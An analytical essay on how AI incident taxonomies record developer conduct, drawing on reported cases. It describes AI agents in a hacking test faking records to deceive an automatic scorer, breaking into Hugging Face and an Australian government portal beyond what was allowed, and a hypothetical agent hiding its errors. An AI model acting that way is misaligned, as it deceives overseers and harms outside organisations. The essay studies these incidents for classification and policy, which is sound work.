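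The agents also falsified records of their own actions, which in a person would suggest a guilty mind. METR found faked entries, all small-scale, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. This is evidence that they knew they were breaking the rules of the test, but it doesn't show that they wanted to damage Hugging Face.

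#### What did the companies expect?

Critch and Russell designed *TASRA* for harms to a whole society. None of these four cases clearly reaches that scale, so the types in the table show only where similar but larger harms would go.

Taken literally, the tree classifies all four cases as willful indifference, even the one where spies deceived Anthropic. The first three answers are yes because OpenAI and Anthropic are each a unified group, expect their models to have a major effect on society, and expect some danger, which is why they test the models for hacking ability. The fourth answer is no because neither company wants to hurt anyone. Any company that took the risks of its products seriously enough to test for them would get the same label.

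It makes more sense to ask what the company expected from the particular use. OpenAI and Anthropic expected their hacking tests to stay sealed, and the Medicare test to produce an answer about medicine spending. None of these should have had a major effect on anyone outside, so the type is "bigger than expected". Critch and Russell illustrate this type with a story in which a test program's output leaks from a laboratory, which is fairly close to what happened. For the espionage, the same approach means treating the spies as the creators of the attacking system they built from Claude. The tree's wording doesn't clearly allow this, but the alternative is to ignore the spies altogether.

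The warnings could move the Hugging Face case to willful indifference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board in early July or understand what the communication between agents meant. It concedes that, with hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response. If that is accurate, different employees knew different things. One team had seen agents on the internet in May, the people on call had linked the June activity to a message board, and responders in July knew that agents had taken over a server. Under the American legal rule that adds up what employees know, OpenAI knew all of this when it restarted the tests, although perhaps nobody expected, in the ordinary sense of the word,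 an attack on another company.

METR can't determine whether OpenAI was careless, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and the quality of its response. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it. Even if an independent investigator found carelessness, neither the MIT labels nor the *TASRA* type would change, because neither scheme takes into account how careful the developer was. The classifications would change only if the investigator found that someone had expected the harm.

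The same uncertainty affects the Medicare case. Around 26 May, about three weeks before an agent got into the Medicare portal, the internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. This was a less direct warning, because OpenAI's report doesn't connect that team with the people who ran the Medicare test, and the agent in that test apparently had permission to use the internet.

### Harm during a test

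MIT's definition of deployment requires end users, so the table labels three of the four cases Pre-deployment, even though every organisation the agents broke into was an outsider. "Pre-deployment" suggests a fault that has not yet hurt anybody, such as a coding error in an unfinished product. A regulator looking for harm to the public under the Post-deployment label would miss the attack on Hugging Face.

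The Medicare case shows that the label can depend solely on who asked the question. A researcher at OpenAI asked an agent a question, and the agent broke into a government server while searching the live internet for an answer. If a paying customer had asked the same question and the agent had done the same thing, the label would be Post-deployment, even though Services Australia would have had the same problem.

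The "pre-deployment" label is still useful for prevention. Companies remove safeguards for these tests to find out what the underlying model can do. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. These are the companies' own results, and both have products to defend. But if the results are roughly right, a model can be more dangerous to outsiders before release than after it, and the remedy is to seal and monitor the tests. The label points readers towards that remedy, but it doesn't show outsiders whether the system could reach them.

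GPT-5.6 Sol also makes Timing hard to code. OpenAI sells the model, but the copies in the Hugging Face attack ran with reduced safeguards inside a test. A coder could count the model as Post-deployment, going by the product, or as Pre-deployment, going by the copies. If the coder goes by the product, the attack involved one deployed model and one undeployed model, and Timing should be Other. The table has Pre-deployment because the research model did most of the damage. The timing of Anthropic's breaches is also uncertain. Anthropic describes its safety testing as happening before release but doesn't give the date of each run, so a coder can't check whether Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 was already on sale.

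The AI Incident Database uses the same definition of deployment for its automatic MIT labels. If it applied the definition strictly, these three cases would be among its very few Pre-deployment incidents. An automatic classifier could easily mislabel them, since a news story about an agent hacking a government portal reads like a story about a finished product. Each taxonomy's contributors are responsible for it, so they would have to supply a better definition.

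### What the developer did afterwards

Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", but much of his criticism concerned what OpenAI did afterwards. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by the delay in telling his government. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts the delay from 18 June, the American date of the breach, which makes it 84 days. It dates the discovery to 11 August, so OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, which is a failure of monitoring. For the remaining 30 days, OpenAI knew but had not told the Australians.

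OpenAI attributed those 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". Some delay is understandable, since its review had found activity on several Australian government sites, but OpenAI had been much faster in July. It told the maker of the software service about a weakness the day after finding that agents had taken over the service, and it told Hugging Face about its agents the day it found the evidence. Anthropic notified the organisations three days after identifying its incidents. The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. The government's systems had also failed to detect the agent in June.

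None of this affects the labels. If OpenAI had telephoned Services Australia on 12 August, or had never told anyone, the breach would still be AI, Intentional and Pre-deployment, and *TASRA* would still class it as bigger than expected. Both schemes classify what led to a harm, and the notification came after the harm. Good conduct doesn't affect the labels either. The espionage labels would be the same if Anthropic had left the spies' accounts open.

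One could record the delay as a separate risk. While OpenAI kept quiet, somebody else might have found the portal's weakness, and the portal's owner had no reason to look for it. The Entity would clearly be Human. Intent would depend on whether anyone at OpenAI expected the delay to leave the portal exposed. Timing has no sensible answer, because whether customers were using the agent has no bearing on a late warning to the portal's owner. *TASRA* fits no better, since its questions are about what people expected from an AI system, not from their own silence. The nearest of MIT's 24 subdomains is probably lack of transparency, but that is mainly about how hard it is to understand an AI system's decisions.

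A government may care about the delay as much as the breach. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. By December the government had also ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review, and according to Information Age the affair had strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. The tabled documents added much detail about who knew what and when, but they would not change any label in the table.

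Disclosure also determines which incidents anyone can classify. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected its models, and Services Australia had not detected OpenAI's agent, so three of these break-ins might never have entered any database if the companies had said nothing. METR's investigators wrote that they were aware, while writing their report, that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after incidents. A collection of incidents has the same problem, because a company that searches its own records and reports what it finds will appear in it more often than one that doesn't look.

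## Do several dimensions settle where developer conduct belongs?

With a fixed list, people argue about whether an event was misuse, a malfunction or the company's fault. Perhaps coders could avoid this by answering several separate questions about each event instead of choosing one heading. Then nobody would have to decide which heading developer conduct goes under.

A single event can involve misalignment, misuse and misconduct at once. Suppose a company releases a bookkeeping agent despite warnings from its staff that the agent hides its own errors. A thief uses the agent to move money out of a charity's account, and along the way the agent deletes the record of a failed transfer requested by the charity's treasurer. There was misalignment because the agent hid a mistake from the people it should serve, misuse because the thief used it to do harm, and misconduct because the company ignored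 a warning.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes a general case for this approach. AI changes too quickly for static categories, Chin argues, and psychiatrists and developmental psychologists met a similar problem when their categories could not capture complicated cases. (They combined dimensions with categories, though, and did not abandon the categories.)

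The argument works for description. An investigator can record both that Uber's engineers switched off a brake and that competition put them under pressure, without deciding which the crash was "really" about. But this helps with developer conduct only if at least one of the questions is about it.

### Same labels, different conduct

None of the three questions in the MIT taxonomy is. For the same bad medical advice, the careful company and the careless one can both get the labels AI, Unintentional and Post-deployment. Suppose somebody claimed to have a rule for working out misconduct from the labels:

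misconduct = f(entity, intent, timing)

The function f can give only one output for these labels, but it would have to give "no" for the careful company and "yes" for the careless one, so no such rule can exist. Training the coders better would not help, because they already coded both events correctly.

More data would help only a little. If investigators looked into a thousand events with these labels and found misconduct in 300, a regulator would know that such events deserve attention, but not whether the next one involved misconduct.

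The natural reply is that this defeats three particular dimensions and not the method. Anyone can add more.

### Seven dimensions instead of three

Chin uses seven:

| Dimension | What the coder decides |
|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the harm is intentional or unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the model succeeds at something people don't want, or fails at something they do want |
| Entity | Whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both together |
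| Polarity | Whether one agent causes the harm, or several interacting agents do |
| Linearity | Whether the harm follows a direct chain of events, or involves feedback loops and cascades |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity, or spills over to outsiders |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect, or a consequence of some earlier effect |

Six of these dimensions have two levels and Entity has three, which gives 3 × 2⁶ = 192 combinations, compared with 27 in the MIT taxonomy. But the careful company and the careless one match on all seven. In both cases the harm is unintentional, the model fails at something people want, the AI gives the advice, only one agent is involved, the chain is direct, the injured people are the product's users, and the injury is a first-order effect. The four extra dimensions don't separate the two companies because none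 of them concerns how careful the developer was.

The malicious company is classified differently on both Intent and Competency, because its harm is intentional and its model succeeds at something people don't want. But the two classifications change together, so Competency adds little to Intent here.

Chin's extra dimensions are more useful for other problems. Polarity separates a stock market crash caused by many interacting programs from a fault in one program. Reach could record that an attack during a company's internal test hurt outsiders, which MIT's Pre-deployment label doesn't show. But Chin makes this harder by labelling cyber offence "Internalized" in an example, although the victims of a cyberattack usually have no part in the activity that harms them. A coder who followed that example would give the attack on Hugging Face the same label.

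Chin applies the scheme to six broad risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For four of the six, the Entity is "Variable", which means that who causes the risk depends on the case. Nine of the 42 cells in the summary table are "Variable", and two more would be if the table matched the text, which also gives "Variable" for the Competency and Order of gradual loss of control. "Variable" appears this often partly because Chin codes whole classes of risk. A particular cyberattack has a particular attacker, so the scheme would probably give more definite answers for single incidents.

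Chin's scheme places developer conduct among the remedies, as the recent fixed lists do. For unintentional risks, Chin recommends better accountability and analysis of what caused past failures. Chin accepts that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that other dimensions may be useful. The MIT AI Risk Initiative added the paper to its repository in December 2025 as another source of risks for its coders to classify, not as a set of new questions for them to answer.

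### Adding the missing information

The smallest fix to the MIT taxonomy would be to divide the Human level into developers, deployers, users and other people. A search for risks caused by developers would then no longer return those caused by fraudsters or slow legislators. This change would take little work and make the database more useful immediately. But it wouldn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and the search would miss every document that attributes the company's choices to "the model".

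A new dimension for the standard of care would deal with the first of these gaps. Its levels could be proper care, a lapse, and not known. This would separate the careful company from the careless one, and the company that tested its model and published a warning from the one that knew of the danger and didn't care.

The coder would need a standard to apply, such as industry custom or the law. Custom may be lax, the law may not cover the case yet, and both change. A test that hardly anyone ran in 2023 may be routine three years later. The standard of the time seems fairest, since courts judge negligence by what people could have known when they acted. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points to this feature of negligence law and argues that people should assess AI systems the same way, against targets fixed in advance. A coder who knows that patients died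 will find that hard to ignore, which is a reason to have someone else record what the company knew at each date before the coder sees the outcome.

A larger difficulty is that outsiders seldom have the facts. METR's investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, so a coder would have to enter "not known" for the attack on Hugging Face, and probably for most recent incidents. Those entries would still be useful because they would show how rarely anyone investigates. The current labels don't distinguish events that investigators cleared from events that nobody looked into.

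Entering "lapse" beside a company's name also creates a legal problem, because the coder is making an accusation. The database could record the source of each finding, such as a court, a regulator, the company's own admission or a newspaper, and let readers decide how far to trust it.

Even with these precautions, a single care label for each event would fail whenever two organisations were involved. If a developer skipped a test but the hospital that bought the chatbot reviewed it properly, the event would include both a lapse and proper care.

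### One row for each contribution

This suggests a more thorough repair, in which coders describe each contribution to an event separately. The table does this for the careless company, variant (b). It keeps the MIT labels and adds columns for the party and for care.

| Contribution | Party | Entity | Intent | Timing | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skip the safety test | Developer | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment | Lapse |
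| The company releases the model | Developer | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment | Lapse |
| The model gives dangerous medical advice | AI system | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | Does not apply |
| A patient follows the advice | User | Human | Unintentional | Post-deployment | Proper care |

A coder who had to give the whole event one set of labels would probably choose those in the third row, which leave out the company. In this table, the company has two rows of its own. If the company then ignored complaints for a month, the coder would add a fifth row, labeled Human and Post-deployment, to record another lapse. The coder no longer has to choose a main actor, and Intent in each row always refers to the party in that row.

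For the careful company, the first row would be about staff who ran the test and found nothing, and both developer rows would have "proper care". The indifferent and malicious companies would still look alike, because MIT's definition of "intentional" covers any harm that somebody expected. The coder would have to split that level into harm that the party wanted and harm that it only expected. With that change, the release row differs for every company:

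- Careful: unexpected harm, proper care.
- Careless: unexpected harm, a lapse.
- Aware and indifferent: expected harm, a lapse.
- Malicious: wanted harm, a lapse.
- Tested and warned: expected harm, proper care.

One combination is left over, in which a developer wants the harm and meets every standard. A lawful weapons maker might fit it.

This is the best of the three repairs, but it has two drawbacks. Every event has a great many contributors, including whoever made the computer chips, so coders need a rule for which ones to list. One workable rule is to include the AI system, the people harmed, and anyone who had a duty to prevent that kind of harm. Coders would also have more work, since the 988 incidents with MIT labels in the AI Incident Database would need nearly 4,000 rows at four rows each.

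Using several rows per event also makes counting harder. Three of the four rows above (75%) are Human. If a coder split the first row into one for the manager who cancelled the test and one for an engineer who didn't object, the share would rise to 80%, even though the event was the same. Percentages of rows are therefore close to meaningless. It is safer to count events with at least one row where a developer lapsed, which is also the number a regulator would want.

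The method suits incidents much better than predictions. Slattery and colleagues have their coders follow the wording of each source, and an entry such as "unfair bias" doesn't contain enough information to fill one row, let alone four.

Giving each contribution its own row also works badly when the harm comes from how the contributions fit together. *TASRA* includes a story in which scientists release a free program that predicts things about people from data that anyone can get or buy. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of these applicants can't find work and turn to theft, the police use the same program to choose suspects, and news of the arrests feeds back into the program and reinforces its predictions. A coder could write a row for each of several thousand employers, and each might have acted no worse than its competitors. None of the rows would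 record the feedback loop that caused the harm. So the coder has to record some information, such as Chin's label for feedback loops, for the event as a whole, and the rest for each contribution.

### Who chose the questions?

No description of an event is complete, so whoever picks the dimensions decides what later readers can find. The care column exists only because somebody thought care was worth recording. The MIT team recorded timing instead, so readers can look up how many risks arise before release but not how many involve negligence.

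In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems from medicine to apartheid, Bowker and Star (1999) write that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." They consider this unavoidable and not always bad, but they call it an ethical choice and therefore dangerous, especially once people stop noticing that anyone made it.

One of their examples closely resembles the proposal to replace headings with several labels. From October 1997, a US government directive let people choose more than one race on official forms, including the census. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington over the issue. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the option because they feared it would blur distinctions that mattered for policy. The change meant that nobody had to choose just one race, but it started a new argument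 about what the totals would mean and who would use them.

The same could happen with AI incidents. A company that skipped a test could truthfully tick both "misalignment" and "misconduct", and then publish a report on its misalignment incidents. Großmann notes that METR's investigation called the Hugging Face attack a "misalignment incident". The name fits the agents' behavior, but a reader who sees only that name would not think to ask about the warnings OpenAI's staff had received.

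Cases that the dimensions leave out tend to end up under "Other". *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) studies the boxes people tick when nothing else fits, such as "none of the above", "don't know" and "not elsewhere classified". These answers look alike in the totals but can mean very different things, since someone may refuse to answer a survey out of fear or boredom, or because the question makes no sense to them. MIT's "Other" also groups unlike cases together, on a smaller scale.

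Important things can also end up in a residual category because they are rare. The official list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand had 77 categories for jobs "not elsewhere classified", and the statisticians put an occupation there if too few people did it. Star points out that the prime minister belongs in one of them by that rule. Similarly, so few of the repository's entries concern malicious AI developers that a team wanting a tidy scheme could easily decide not to give them their own level.

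Star's most serious example is the early history of AIDS. One of the first names for the disease was "gay-related immune deficiency". For several years, patients who were not gay men, such as people who had received blood transfusions, fitted no category. Most of the first patients were gay men, but the name made the other cases harder to understand.

This objection is correct, but it applies at least as much to fixed lists, which also reflect choices about what to show. Dimensions have a modest advantage because somebody can add a column without moving every event to a new heading. But coders must still go back over the old events to fill in the column, and the old sources may not contain the information they need. Bowker and Star recommend that designers keep examining what their "other" categories hide and build systems that people can rearrange later. A simple first step for the MIT taxonomy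 would be to split "Other" into "both" and "unclear", as the early drafts did. If "both" turned out to be common, that would be good evidence for coding contributions separately.

### Who takes charge of the problem?

Officials and managers often have to choose one heading, because someone must be responsible for each problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) mentions the Alignment Project, a £15 million programme within the UK's AI Security Institute. Suppose a sociologist asks a fund like this for money to study why companies ignore warnings from their own staff. The proposal qualifies only if developer conduct is part of alignment; otherwise the sociologist needs another fund, and there may not be one. The official can't decide the application by consulting a database that records misalignment, misuse and misconduct separately.

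How work is classified can also affect people's jobs. Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which dealt with harm from existing products. Both kinds of team work on preventing harm from AI.

One reply is to make a different party responsible for dealing with each contribution. In the bookkeeping agent case, the police would look for the thief, engineers would correct the agent's tendency to hide mistakes, and a regulator would ask why the company ignored its staff. This works well after an incident, particularly where the law already assigns duties by role, as the EU's AI Act does. It works less well for deciding what to fund beforehand. A funder with one grant left has to choose between a better training method and a study of how companies handle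 warnings, and no set of labels determines which should come first.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) recommends judging all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, without arbitrary distinctions between them. That is a good principle for the funder, but it requires reviewers who can compare two very different kinds of work. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, instead want major conferences to divide alignment papers into subareas with separate pools of reviewers. They cite a finding that researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety tend to cite their own side. Specialists probably judge papers in their own area better, but a paper on how a company's incentives affect the way it trains its models might suit neither pool.

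Another possibility is to govern organisations and machines separately. *Normative active inference* (2025), a paper on building legal norms into AI systems, distinguishes actor governance, which concerns organisations, from agent governance, which concerns the conduct of autonomous systems, and puts misalignment under the latter. Developer conduct then clearly falls to whoever governs organisations. This is probably the most practical division, though those responsible for each side would have to share what they learn. At OpenAI, for example, the agents' cheating and the leaky test environment were separate faults, but each made the other worse.

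The dimensions don't determine an owner, so somebody has to choose one. That choice depends on who has the skills, legal powers and money, and these can change while the facts of an event stay the same. A government could move responsibility for skipped safety tests from its technology ministry to its consumer regulator without recoding any incidents.

### What does "alignment" cover?

The dispute over whether developer conduct belongs inside AI alignment is partly about who owns the problem and partly about what "alignment" means, and a complete description of an event doesn't settle either question.

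In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known narrow definition of alignment: an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. A system that buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned system can make serious mistakes, including moral ones, and could even build an unaligned system by accident.

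Christiano prefers the narrow definition because a broader one would include many problems that he thinks are much less urgent and that people would probably solve with quite different techniques. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, and he has no strong view about whether this problem should be called "alignment", but he insists that it needs its own name. He also admits that "trying" and "what H wants" are imprecise.

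Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use a wider definition of alignment, which they divide into direct and social. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example of a direct alignment failure, Ted wants a program that screens job applications without racial bias, so he removes race from the data, but the program infers it from names and addresses. In another example, Mark builds a program to keep people on a social network, finds out that it increases political polarisation, and does not change course. This is a failure of social rather than direct alignment because the program did exactly what Mark built it to do.

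Mark's case is similar to that of the indifferent company, and Korinek and Balwit want society to respond partly by enforcing existing norms on developers and operators. They also describe organisations as agents with their own goals. On that view, getting a company to serve the public resembles getting an AI system to serve a company. One could naturally conclude that they count developer conduct as part of alignment.

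Several dimensions settle where developer conduct belongs only up to a point. The program was already increasing polarisation before Mark found out, so social alignment, as defined, had already failed. We learn a lot about Mark from his decision to carry on, but the definition doesn't require that decision for social alignment to fail. Social alignment therefore covers the harm that bad conduct causes, but doesn't measure how bad the conduct was.

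Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, ties alignment more directly to developer conduct. Lange argues that developers whose AI assistants deal with users over long periods owe those users four fiduciary duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first. Criteria for alignment follow from these duties, which apply whether or not the user is harmed. A company that skipped a safety test could therefore fail at alignment even if its model worked perfectly.

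The table applies these three positions to the four companies. It assumes that patients consulted the model over several months, that Christiano's operator H is the company, and that the first three companies' models were trying to give good advice.

| Company | Christiano: alignment failure? | Korinek and Balwit: alignment failure? | Lange: alignment failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Careful | No | Yes, direct | No |
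| (b) Careless | No | Yes, direct | Yes |
| (c) Aware and indifferent | No | Yes, social | Yes |
| (d) Malicious | No | Yes, social | Yes |

None of the four events is an alignment failure by Christiano's definition, all of them are by Korinek and Balwit's, and three are by Lange's. These writers could still agree on every fact about the four companies, including who skipped which test and what they expected to happen. An "alignment failure" column would therefore record which definition the coder preferred. Even under Christiano's definition, the malicious company's case counts as a failure if H is the patient, and the facts don't determine who H should be.

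People therefore have to choose between the definitions on other grounds. One argument for a wide definition is that a narrow one makes it too easy to ignore the companies. Lazar and Nelson hold that only a sociotechnical approach, which looks at people and institutions as well as machines, can limit the dangers of advanced AI. *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, a notice from Lazar's research group, describes this as placing the risks of AI within the wider systems that AI is part of. But their subject is AI *safety*, so someone could agree with all of it and still use "alignment" for the narrower technical problem.

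Großmann gives a reason to be wary of very wide definitions of misalignment. If any harmful result counts as evidence of misalignment, the term explains every failure and nobody can test whether it applies. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called this aligned. If Transformers later severely damaged society, someone who judged by results would have to call the same act misaligned, and it isn't clear how many years one should wait before deciding. This is an objection to definitions based on consequences but not to Lange's, because a developer can know its duties in advance.

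Jha and colleagues doubt that one broad concept can work. They treat alignment as a relation, so anyone who uses the word has to specify what should be aligned with what. They find three common aims in research: making a model reliably do what its developer intends, keeping AI systems from worsening harmful social trends in the settings where people use them, and preventing future systems from taking control. Developer conduct fits best under the second, because Jha and colleagues allow that failures there can come from a developer's blind spots, lack of caution or "self-consciously nefarious motives".

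They argue that these aims can conflict. Making a model less likely to invent facts would help patients who ask it about medicines, but someone worried about an AI takeover might object that it also makes the model more capable, and so more dangerous if its goals are bad. They conclude that no single ideal of alignment can include all these aims, because one measure can advance one aim and set back another. That conclusion goes slightly too far, since public health is still one field even though it includes conflicting aims, such as keeping schools open and stopping an epidemic. But the argument shows that a laboratory can't report progress on "alignment" in general without specifying which aim it means.

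The narrow definition with a separate word for misconduct seems clearer for studying developer conduct. Korinek and Balwit's definition groups careful and careless companies together. Lange's separates them, but it would count a company as failing at alignment when its model did nothing wrong, which most engineers would find confusing. Lange's duties are also owed to users, and the Australian agency was not a user, so those duties would not cover OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach.

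Word choice has practical effects in law. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" but doesn't distinguish between different aims when it discusses audits. An auditor could check whether a model can copy itself when the regulator was worried about racial bias, or the reverse. Neither audit would reveal that the company had cancelled a safety test unless somebody had also asked the auditor to look at the company.
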